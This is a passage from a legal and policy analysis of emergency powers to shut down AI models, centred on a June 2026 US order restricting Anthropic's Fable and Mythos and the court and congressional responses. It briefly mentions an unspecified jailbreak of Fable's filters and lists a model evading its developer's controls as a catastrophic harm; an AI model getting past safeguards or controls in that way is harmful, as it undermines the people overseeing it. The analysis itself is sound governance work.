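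They might also disagree about what to compare the model with. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could produce everything Amazon got from Fable. If so, Fable arguably did not contribute materially to any danger, because an attacker loses nothing when it goes offline. But if officials must always subtract what other models can do, each developer can excuse its own model by citing another. A drafter should decide this openly, since it was the main factual dispute in June and none of the five texts addresses it.

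Two other proposals in Congress are not yet detailed enough to test against the facts. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", with the legislative text to follow. Senate negotiators want a power to block unsafe models, and a company could challenge a block in federal court, but they had published no text when Stan (2026) described the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

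California's version, as the Lost Coast Outpost report describes it, adds the condition that a company has refused to contain a system that has gone awry before the state can order a shutdown. Officials would have to ask the company to act first, which makes the order a last resort and leaves a useful record. But a refusal would also help to satisfy the legal test for a shutdown, as Anthropic's decision to let the 90-minute deadline pass in June would have done. The rule is fair only if officials must put the request in writing and explain the danger, so that a reviewer can tell a reckless refusal from a reasonable one.

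### Who decides, and who has to prove the case

A single minister can decide fastest. Sobel's clause gives the whole decision to the Secretary of State. The US bill makes the Homeland Security Secretary act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Consultation could catch a technical mistake, and it might have helped in June, when Commerce consulted no other agency, according to its own export chief. But the Secretary does not need the others' agreement, and the president can fire all of them. If a president wanted to punish a company, making a loyal Secretary consult other loyal officials would add little protection.

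Anthropic has proposed that a judge decide before a model is suspended. Under a draft bill that leaked in October, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to suspend a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. Anthropic had reason to want someone outside the executive to decide, because it had just lost two models to an executive letter.

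Asking a judge need not take weeks, since judges approve search warrants at night. The larger delay in Anthropic's draft comes earlier, because registered evaluators would first assess the model and then have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce. In June the warning came by telephone from Amazon, which was not a registered evaluator. Under the draft's reported terms, officials might have had to wait for an evaluator to confirm the claim before bringing a case.

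Safety campaigners disliked the draft for this reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. This reading is fair given how quickly the June letter worked, although it assumes that the letter was lawful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic then promised to revise the bill.

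Rasser would give the decision to a body outside the cabinet, with leaders serving fixed, staggered terms and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. He concedes that critics are right about the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30 staff and whose leaders the Commerce Secretary can remove. Others fear that AI companies would capture a new agency. Rasser replies that capture already happened in June, when one company's private warning to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown of another company's product without independent validation. He is right about the danger of a private channel, but Congress might not keep a new agency independent and well funded for long.

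The EU has a modest version of the same idea. The Commission makes the decision, but an independent scientific panel can send it a formal alert about a model, which prompts an evaluation.

Any such body will need outside testers, who can also have conflicts of interest. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The California panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, and it wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators so long as the payment did not depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report a favourable result, but the pressure Saurous described remains because evaluators may still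 hope to be hired again.

A statute must also settle who carries the burden of proof. The June letter imposed a licence requirement, so Anthropic had to persuade Commerce to let it resume. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could instead demand an expedited hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Rasser wants the same rule throughout. It would barely slow the government down, because the order can take effect before the hearing, and weak evidence would count against the official who relied on it.

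### Reasons, notice and preserved evidence

An official who must give written reasons has to state a purpose at the time, and the government cannot substitute a better one later. Sacks and Lutnick emphasised different dangers in June. If an official had signed a finding on the first day, a reviewer would have known which danger the restriction was meant to address.

The US bill requires the Secretary to send Congress a report on the determination, the actions ordered and the company involved. It sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to give the company any reasons. Anthropic could have made the same complaint under this bill that it made about Lutnick's letter.

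Sobel's clause is stricter about timing. The minister must lay a report with reasons before Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. If an equivalent rule had applied to the June order, the government would have had to explain the order publicly by 19 June, eleven days before the controls ended. Some of the evidence would have been secret, but a minister can usually describe the kind of danger and the reason for choosing a shutdown without publishing instructions for a cyberattack.

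The clause is much weaker in protecting the affected company. When the minister uses the enforcement powers in subsection (6), such as closing premises or turning off systems over a suspected offence, the company is entitled to written notice and reasons. It can also apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. These rights do not apply to a shutdown direction under subsection (1), so Computer Weekly's account, in which a data centre could challenge a decision to shut it down, overstates what the text provides.

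Perversely, an operator that the minister suspects of breaking the rules gets a hearing before a judge who can award it money, while an operator that obeys the direction at once gets no special remedy. The obedient operator could still seek ordinary judicial review, as anyone affected by a minister's decision can, but the clause does not offer it compensation. A short amendment extending subsection (7) to directions under subsection (1) would fix this.

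In the EU, a company is entitled to know the exact grounds for a measure against it. A 2019 regulation on product safety enforcement, which the AI Act applies to these cases, also gives the company at least ten working days to respond before the measure is taken. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first, but must then hear the company and promptly review the measure. If the US government had given Anthropic ten working days from 12 June, the period would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick first relaxed the order. The ordinary procedure is too slow for an emergency, so a timely response depends almost entirely on how readily the Commission uses the urgent one.

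Users need notice as well. Once an order has arrived, the US bill requires the company to tell users about it and how it might affect them, "to the extent practicable". Advance warning would help a hospital switch to another system, but it could also help an attacker finish an attack before the order takes effect. The bill provides no remedy for users. Only the company may petition the Secretary or use the bill's route to court.

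Evidence needs to be preserved because the system under review keeps changing. Anthropic trained a new filter during the outage, and by 1 July the version of Fable that had alarmed officials was no longer in public use. The US bill would require a company to keep the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how it was running). This is a good rule, but the June dispute was about Fable's filters, and a company could keep the main model's weights and logs without keeping the filters that had failed. The bill should explicitly require companies to keep safeguards as well.

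The bill's duty to preserve records also does not cover the government's own. To judge Lutnick's decision, a reviewer would want Amazon's report, a note of each telephone call and whatever technical advice officials received that Friday. A statute could require the department to seal a copy of these records when it issues an order.

### Steps short of a shutdown

The US bill requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The actions it lists range from suspending particular accounts to stopping the model altogether. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the Secretary would also consider throttling, disabling a single capability and moving customers to an earlier version of the model.

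In June, those options would have let officials ask Anthropic to take Fable's cybersecurity functions offline and keep its other functions running, assuming Anthropic could reliably separate the two. The bill would not have required officials to explain why they rejected that option. A drafter who wants the word "proportionate" to have a practical effect should require officials to name the next milder measure in the order and explain why it would fail.

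Narrow measures carry the risk that fewer people would notice the government cutting off one troublesome newspaper or campaign group than closing a model. The US bill would let the Secretary identify accounts that pose a risk of violating the law or even the company's terms of service, and an emergency order could then suspend them. An incident must still have occurred, but the bill does not expressly require the suspended account to be connected to it.

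Sobel's clause provides for shutting down an AI system or a whole data centre, but it gives the minister no list of milder steps. A data centre may serve many customers who have never used the system in question. Operators would have to hold emergency exercises, and they could reopen a data centre after a shutdown only once they had reported the incident and taken measures to prevent another.

The EU can avoid issuing an order. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding in a formal decision. Anthropic also made promises as its June controls ended, but no formal decision made them binding. It is easier to hold both sides to a binding text with defined terms than to an understanding reached while the company's product is switched off.

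Rasser sets out the most complete scale of responses. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the developer would have to narrow access and keep better logs. A highly dangerous capability would justify temporary restrictions if users could bypass its safeguards. An acute national security threat would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

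The ladder would have improved the June argument without ending it. Fable belonged on the lowest step by Anthropic's account, and on the third or fourth by Sacks's. A patch solved the problem to the government's satisfaction, which slightly favours Anthropic's account, though officials could reply that Anthropic wrote the patch so quickly because its models were offline. The ladder would have helped mainly by requiring someone to check Amazon's claim and then choose a step in writing.

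### Running the clock

Deadlines are the easiest limits to test, because anyone can check them against a calendar. If the Homeland Security Secretary had issued the June order under the US bill at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic would have had 48 hours, until Sunday afternoon, to petition for reconsideration. It would have had no right to see the reasons for the order, which would have stayed in force meanwhile.

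If Anthropic had filed at the last moment, the Secretary would have had until Friday 19 June to decide. Under the bill, silence would have counted as a refusal. Anthropic would have had until 11 August, six weeks after the real controls ended, to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. But it could have gone to court on the Monday, because nothing in the bill makes the company wait for the Secretary's answer.

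Counting silence as refusal gives the company an answer after a week and stops officials from delaying its case by promising one soon. But it also lets the Secretary refuse by doing nothing, which leaves no reasons for anybody to examine.

Rasser chooses the opposite default, under which the order lapses if officials miss a deadline. This gives the people who hold the information a reason to produce it. A serious objection is that a dangerous model could come back because an office was short of staff, and the public would suffer for it. Letting a judge grant a brief extension when the government shows that it needs more time could prevent this.

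Rasser's timetable would also let a government impose and lift a short restriction without ever having to finish the full written determination. A month is a reasonable time for a technical report, but the real controls lasted only 18 days. A 72-hour review that started with Amazon's call on Thursday evening would have ended on Sunday evening, with Fable still public all weekend. Rasser answers critics who think 72 hours too short by describing the review as triage, in which experts would check one specific claim against tests they had already run on the model. If they had confirmed the claim and issued a temporary order, the full determination would have been due in mid-July, two weeks after the real controls ended.

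Shorter orders would fit the June pattern better. A statute could allow an immediate order lasting seven days, renewable only with a fresh written finding. The first renewal would have fallen on 19 June and the second on 26 June, when the government was ready to let Mythos return to selected users anyway. Officials could have acted just as quickly on the first evening, but would have had to justify each further week. Neither the US bill nor Sobel's clause sets an end date for orders, so an order under either could stay in place without any official reconsidering it.

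### Closing the other routes

Even good limits on a new power achieve little if officials can use an existing power without limits instead. The US bill would leave Commerce's export powers untouched, so if another jailbreak didn't count as a "covered incident", a future Commerce Secretary could still send a letter like Lutnick's.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this. Its emergency section would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". But an official could avoid the section's safeguards by citing other grounds. Lutnick's June letter, for example, cited concern about diversion to foreign military intelligence, which a department could argue is a different ground. Anthropic's draft would reportedly stop other departments from suspending models, but that bar does not appear to apply to Commerce, which wrote the letter.

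Congress could define the exclusive route by its effect, so that it covered any order restricting a hosted model because of what the model can do. That would be harder to evade, but it would risk blocking justified export controls, such as those on selling the weights to a hostile army. The law would therefore need an exception for transfers of the model itself.

All these texts leave informal requests almost entirely uncovered. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for two weeks without receiving an order, and neither the US bill nor Sobel's clause would have required officials to record or explain their request. The California panel comes closest to covering such requests, because a refusal has consequences under its scheme. A short rule would cover the rest by requiring any official who asks a developer to withhold or restrict a model to log the request, its reason and its expiry date.

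### Whether written limits restrain governments

No country has used an AI shutdown law often enough to show whether its limits work. The closest evidence comes from states of emergency, in which governments gain extra powers during wars, disasters or unrest.

In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied constitutional emergency provisions, which about nine in ten constitutions contain. They scored how easily each constitution lets a government declare an emergency and how much the executive gains by doing so. They then compared these scores with countries' human rights records and with deaths from natural disasters, adjusting for the severity of the disasters.

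Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, the reverse of what one would expect. Of the explanations they considered, they thought the most likely was that governments were using disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that human rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier. This second finding is more useful for drafting a shutdown law because it concerns what triggers the power and what approval an official needs.

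In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative. For example, if a country's risk in an ordinary year were 4%, it would rise to 7% under an emergency, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

Neither study can easily separate cause from effect. The war or unrest that leads to a declaration can weaken a democracy by itself, and a leader who already wants to dismantle democratic institutions has more reason to declare an emergency. Similarly, a country with a history of coups and weak public services may write a permissive emergency clause into its constitution, then lose more people in an earthquake because its hospitals are poor. Statistical controls help only with the differences that researchers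 can measure.

These studies also offer only indirect evidence about AI. A state of emergency can suspend rights across a country, whereas a shutdown order applies to a named company and model. Lührmann and Rooney compared periods with and without an emergency, so their 75% figure doesn't show whether a seven-day limit works better than a 30-day one. Bjørnskov and Voigt's findings are more relevant to drafting, and give some reason to spend effort on making an order harder to issue. But they also found that giving the executive more power harmed human rights most in autocracies, where courts and legislatures are least able to hold a government to its own constitution.

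## Review by courts after the order has taken effect

Courts are the most powerful of the later checks because they can cancel a shutdown order and make officials produce the records behind it, but they work slowly. On 23 June 2026, one of Anthropic's customers asked a federal court in Washington to strike down an order the Commerce Department had issued eleven days earlier. Fable was available again eight days after the customer sued, and the customer dropped its case, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful.

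### Who can sue

The customer was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company's platform depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing the order during the case.

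Anyone who sues in a US federal court must have "standing", meaning an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Legion could easily describe its injury. It had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", according to the filing quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion added that it could never regain the ground it lost during the outage because the market moves so fast. It made this second claim to support its request for an injunction, which a judge grants only if waiting would cause harm that a later victory cannot repair.

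Causation was harder to show, because Anthropic had switched the models off and Commerce had never given Legion an order. Legion's answer, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, was that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had obeyed a command under threat of enforcement. The Canadian developers strengthen this answer, since they would have lost access however Anthropic complied. A customer with only American staff would have had to argue that a total shutdown was the predictable result of an order Anthropic could not apply user by user. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), so a judge would probably have heard that customer's case too.

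Anthropic had the clearest right to sue but chose not to. When reporters asked about Legion's case, it pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership". It was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, and it needed Commerce's agreement to get its models back quickly. A developer in that position has good reason to negotiate even if it expects to win in court.

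Foreign users have fewer arguments. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so a German firm that lost access to Fable could have argued only that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. US states might have a claim in some export cases. A Lawfare analysis of licences for selling AI chips to China suggested that some states may have standing, depending on their tax laws, as may customers whose own chip orders become slower or more expensive. But a state would struggle to show that it lost much tax revenue from an 18-day outage.

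### Was the June order lawful?

Legion alleged that Commerce had exceeded its powers under three statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). They were the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had relied; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency; and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them.

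Legion argued that no entry on the export control lists covers access to a model in the cloud. A rule planned by the Biden administration would have added an entry for model weights, but Commerce rescinded it in May 2025, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. Legion's argument alone would not have defeated the order, because an "is informed" letter can require a licence for a particular kind of transaction without a list entry, as long as the transaction is an export.

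Commerce's legal case is strongest for the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export law. But an order limited to the weights would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign engineers, possibly including some the company needed to fix the flaw.

To cover customers as well, Commerce would have to treat a model's answers as exports. That is hard to reconcile with its 2016 position on potential access. Concern about dangerous answers also would not by itself justify restricting entire models.

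Challengers have two further arguments, though neither is sure to succeed. The export rules exempt software that its owner has widely disseminated, and the Harvard essay describes this exemption as a plausible argument for Anthropic. But it is awkward to argue both that Fable's users never received the software and that Anthropic had published it to them.

Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA protects from government restriction much as it protects books and films. This argument applies to Lutnick's order too, because the 2018 act cited in his letter generally bars Commerce from controlling items that IEEPA protects in this way. But a model's answers may not count as informational materials. The Treasury, which administers sanctions under IEEPA, has long limited the protection to works that already exist at the time of the transaction, and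 a model writes each answer on request.

Legion had the stronger argument on whether ordinary customers receive an export, and in most disputes with a federal agency that might have been enough to win.

### Why a good argument might still lose

Congress exempted export controls from most of the APA. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts decisions made under the 2018 act from the APA's chapter on judicial review, which lets judges set aside an agency's decision as unlawful or arbitrary. Legion's APA claim could therefore have failed before the judge considered what "export" means.

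A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the agency's powers. The second claim is very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited it to cases where an agency acts entirely outside its delegated powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute.

FedEx tried this against the same department in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act by holding the company liable for illegal exports in packages whose contents it did not know. The judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal.

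The shield changes what a challenger has to prove. Under the APA, a judge would decide for herself what "export" means. In an *ultra vires* case, a doubtful interpretation by Commerce can survive if no statute clearly forbids it. A challenger might argue that the shield does not cover an order outside the 2018 act, because such an order is not a decision made "under" it. Judges are likely to resist this argument, because anyone could then avoid the shield by alleging that an order was illegal.

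The Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, gives challengers some help. President Trump imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The Court held, six to three, that this did not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to give the executive a power of vast economic and political significance. The other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation.

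A challenger to an order like Lutnick's could argue that switching off a product used by hundreds of millions of people is also too large a power to infer from the word "export". The comparison is limited because tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, and Congress plainly did give Commerce power over exports. The three dissenters thought the doctrine had no place in foreign affairs, and the three justices who avoided it might not apply it to a security order either. The ruling more reliably shows that judges will read an emergency statute closely even when a president cites national security. But the tariff challengers had a court with clear authority to hear them, and an opponent of export controls may not.

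### The case Anthropic did bring

Anthropic had gone to court in March over its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop all its limits on military use of its AI model Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

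On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal label followed on 3 March.

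Hegseth based the label on two statutes, so Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the designation under one statute before a trial judge in California. The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, requires challenges to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within 17 days. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government should have heard the company before acting. She also found that Hegseth had broken the procurement statute. She cancelled the designation and the contractor ban, but left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other suppliers. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his authority.

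The Washington court was less receptive, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found ample support for treating Claude as a risk, because Anthropic builds in restrictions that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

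On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

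The two rulings are compatible because they concern different measures. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin struck down the much broader attempt to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated business.

### How far judges should defer

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes differ, but also because they trusted the government to different degrees. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, points to the majority's call for "more deference" on national security assessments.

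The statute defines a supply chain risk as a risk that someone may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this covers hostile actors working by stealth. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, so a company openly enforcing its contract could qualify. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested a different kind of threat.

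Henderson's reading seems better. When a word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in a list, those words usually affect its meaning, and the majority's reading would let the Pentagon treat many ordinary licence terms as security threats. Interpreting a list of verbs also requires no knowledge of AI or warfare, so it is odd for judges to defer on it.

The case for deference is stronger when a judge has to predict what a model will do. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judges cannot test a model themselves, and if they wrongly put a dangerous one back online, others would have to deal with the resulting attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military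 faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had supported the Pentagon in the Washington case, but agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review.

*Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026) reports that nearly 150 former judges told the D.C. Circuit much the same about that phrase. Lin's ruling shows what a judge can examine without technical training. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials prepared one business day after Hegseth announced the result. They first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, then dropped that claim within a week. The day after the label became final, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

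The government also conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. Rao's worry is therefore a reason for caution about all such models and doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out one supplier.

Deference makes sense when officials have used the expertise that judges lack. If government engineers had spent a week testing Fable and reported that the jailbreak gave attackers a new capability, a judge should have hesitated to overrule them. But in June, officials issued a binding order less than a day after Amazon's first call. A judge could reasonably have let the order stand for that weekend and then asked what tests had confirmed the danger. For the technical dispute, the court could have appointed its own expert to repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

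Lin's methods would be harder to use against an export order. She drew on the APA's ban on arbitrary decisions, which doesn't apply to export controls. Anthropic could still have claimed retaliation under the First Amendment, and a constitutional claim would let a judge look at emails and testimony outside the official file. But the company would have needed evidence that officials were punishing it for what it had said. In the Pentagon case, Trump and Hegseth supplied that evidence in their public posts. There is much less public evidence of the motive behind the June order.

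### When the evidence is secret

American judges can read classified evidence without showing it to the company or its lawyers. This keeps the evidence secret, but the judge then hears only the government's explanation of it. Someone who knew the model well might recognise an alarming test result as ordinary behaviour.

Courts have required the government to disclose unclassified evidence even when they could not review the decision itself. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence. Anthropic could have made a similar claim in June, even if a judge had refused to consider whether the order was wise.

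In some British security cases, a "special advocate", a lawyer with security clearance, sees the secret evidence and challenges it for the excluded party. The advocate generally cannot discuss the evidence with that party, which would be a serious handicap in a technical dispute. A court hearing an AI case could reduce the problem by appointing a security-cleared engineer who works for neither side to help the advocate.

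In June this would have mattered most for Lutnick's claim about foreign military intelligence, because Anthropic had no way to contest intelligence about who might be trying to use its models. It did have Amazon's report on the jailbreak and could contest that.

### What the winner receives

A court that rules for the challenger can cancel the order and bar the government from repeating it, but the challenger will rarely get any money. The APA does not allow claims for damages. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but courts seldom treat a temporary restriction on a business as a taking.

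Customers are in an even worse position than developers. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a low price, and the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the First World War. The Supreme Court denied the buyer compensation because the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract. A court would probably have treated Legion's contractual right to use Fable the same way.

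A reasonable argument for this rule is that if the Treasury had to pay for every lost working day, officials might hesitate to stop a model that was about to help someone attack a hospital. But the rule also means the government pays nothing for an unlawful order, and customers have little reason to sue once their service has returned.

### When the order ends before the case does

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so they usually dismiss a case as moot once a ruling can no longer help the plaintiff. The controls on Fable ended a week after Legion sued. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, so its answer would not have been due until late August.

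Legion then dropped the suit. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had never been only about Legion. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), she said the issue was whether an agency "can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question remained open, but a small company has little reason to pay to resolve it for others once its own tools work again.

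Legion might have been able to continue its case, because courts make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must be too short for a court to finish the case in time, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. An 18-day restriction easily meets the time requirement, since the Supreme Court treated even two years as too short in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016).

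It is less certain that another such order could be expected. Legion could have pointed out that Commerce still claimed the power to issue one, and that an administration official had said any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government. Commerce would have replied that another sudden order was unlikely because Anthropic had fixed the flaw and promised earlier testing.

A related rule stops the government from ending a case simply by withdrawing the action under challenge. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and said it had no current reason to put him back. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because that assurance did not rule out relisting him later. Lin applied the same principle to the Pentagon, which was still defending its measures while obeying her injunction. Legion could have relied on it too, although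 Commerce would have said that it lifted the controls because of Anthropic's fix, not the lawsuit.

Faster rulings could avoid some of these problems. If Anthropic had sued on 12 June and received a first ruling as quickly as it did from Judge Lin, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before the controls ended. At the pace of the D.C. Circuit's decision on a stay, it would have come in July, after the controls had ended. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but few would order a model back online on the first night, when they know least about the danger.

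Congress could make later review more reliable by letting anyone who lost access sue for nominal damages. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a claim for nominal damages, even a single dollar, can allow a court to decide a case after the violation is over. The federal government is normally immune from such claims, so Congress would have to allow them. The payments would cost almost nothing, and a court could still rule on a shutdown that had lasted only a weekend.

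Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT led to a longer legal dispute, largely because the regulator later imposed a fine. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Within two weeks the authority published its conditions for lifting the order, including clearer information for users and age checks. OpenAI made changes and restored the service on 28 April.

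The authority kept investigating, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI challenged the decision, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. Because of the fine, OpenAI had a financial reason to continue the case long after ChatGPT was back. But the judgment came about three years after the block and concerned the fine, so it left open whether the authority had been right to block ChatGPT so abruptly.

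## Legislatures, oversight bodies and public inquiries

A congressional committee can investigate an order even if nobody has sued and no law was broken, whereas a federal court needs a plaintiff with a live dispute and decides only whether the order was lawful. The committee can question the Commerce Secretary about an order that has already ended, demand papers that no litigant knew about, and propose changes to the statute. Auditors and inspectors with a permanent mandate can read every letter a department has sent and check whether it treats similar companies alike. A public inquiry can spend months on one episode and question everyone involved, including the company. These bodies can rarely cancel an order themselves, so someone else usually has to act on what they find.

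### What Congress learned about the June order

Congress had very little information at first. Four days after the order to Anthropic, Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs a subcommittee on military cybersecurity, still had not been briefed on the reasons for it, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. Senator Angus King, an independent, had not seen a full justification either, and was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's open dislike of the company.

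On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked him twelve questions, requested answers by 26 June and offered to hear secret material at a classified meeting. They wanted the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the bodies that prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who could decide to restore access.

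Those are the right questions, but Lutnick does not appear to have answered them publicly. On the day of the deadline, he instead sent his second letter to Anthropic. The four members could not force him to answer, because they had written as individuals, not for a committee that could issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for papers or testimony. Their letter achieved none of the four steps of accountability. The public already knew about the order, and the members asked for reasons but got none.

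The House Foreign Affairs Committee got further at a hearing on 14 July, where Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, appeared to request funding. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), covered fines, tariffs and foreign software in cars. It did not mention Anthropic, but committee members raised the subject.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. According to S&P Global, he told her the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. Asked whether his own bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, elsewhere in the department. Anthropic says the centre found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.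 Congress therefore needs to know whether the centre had tested Amazon's technique before Lutnick's letter went out at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and what it had concluded. A committee can request the evaluation by name, if one exists.

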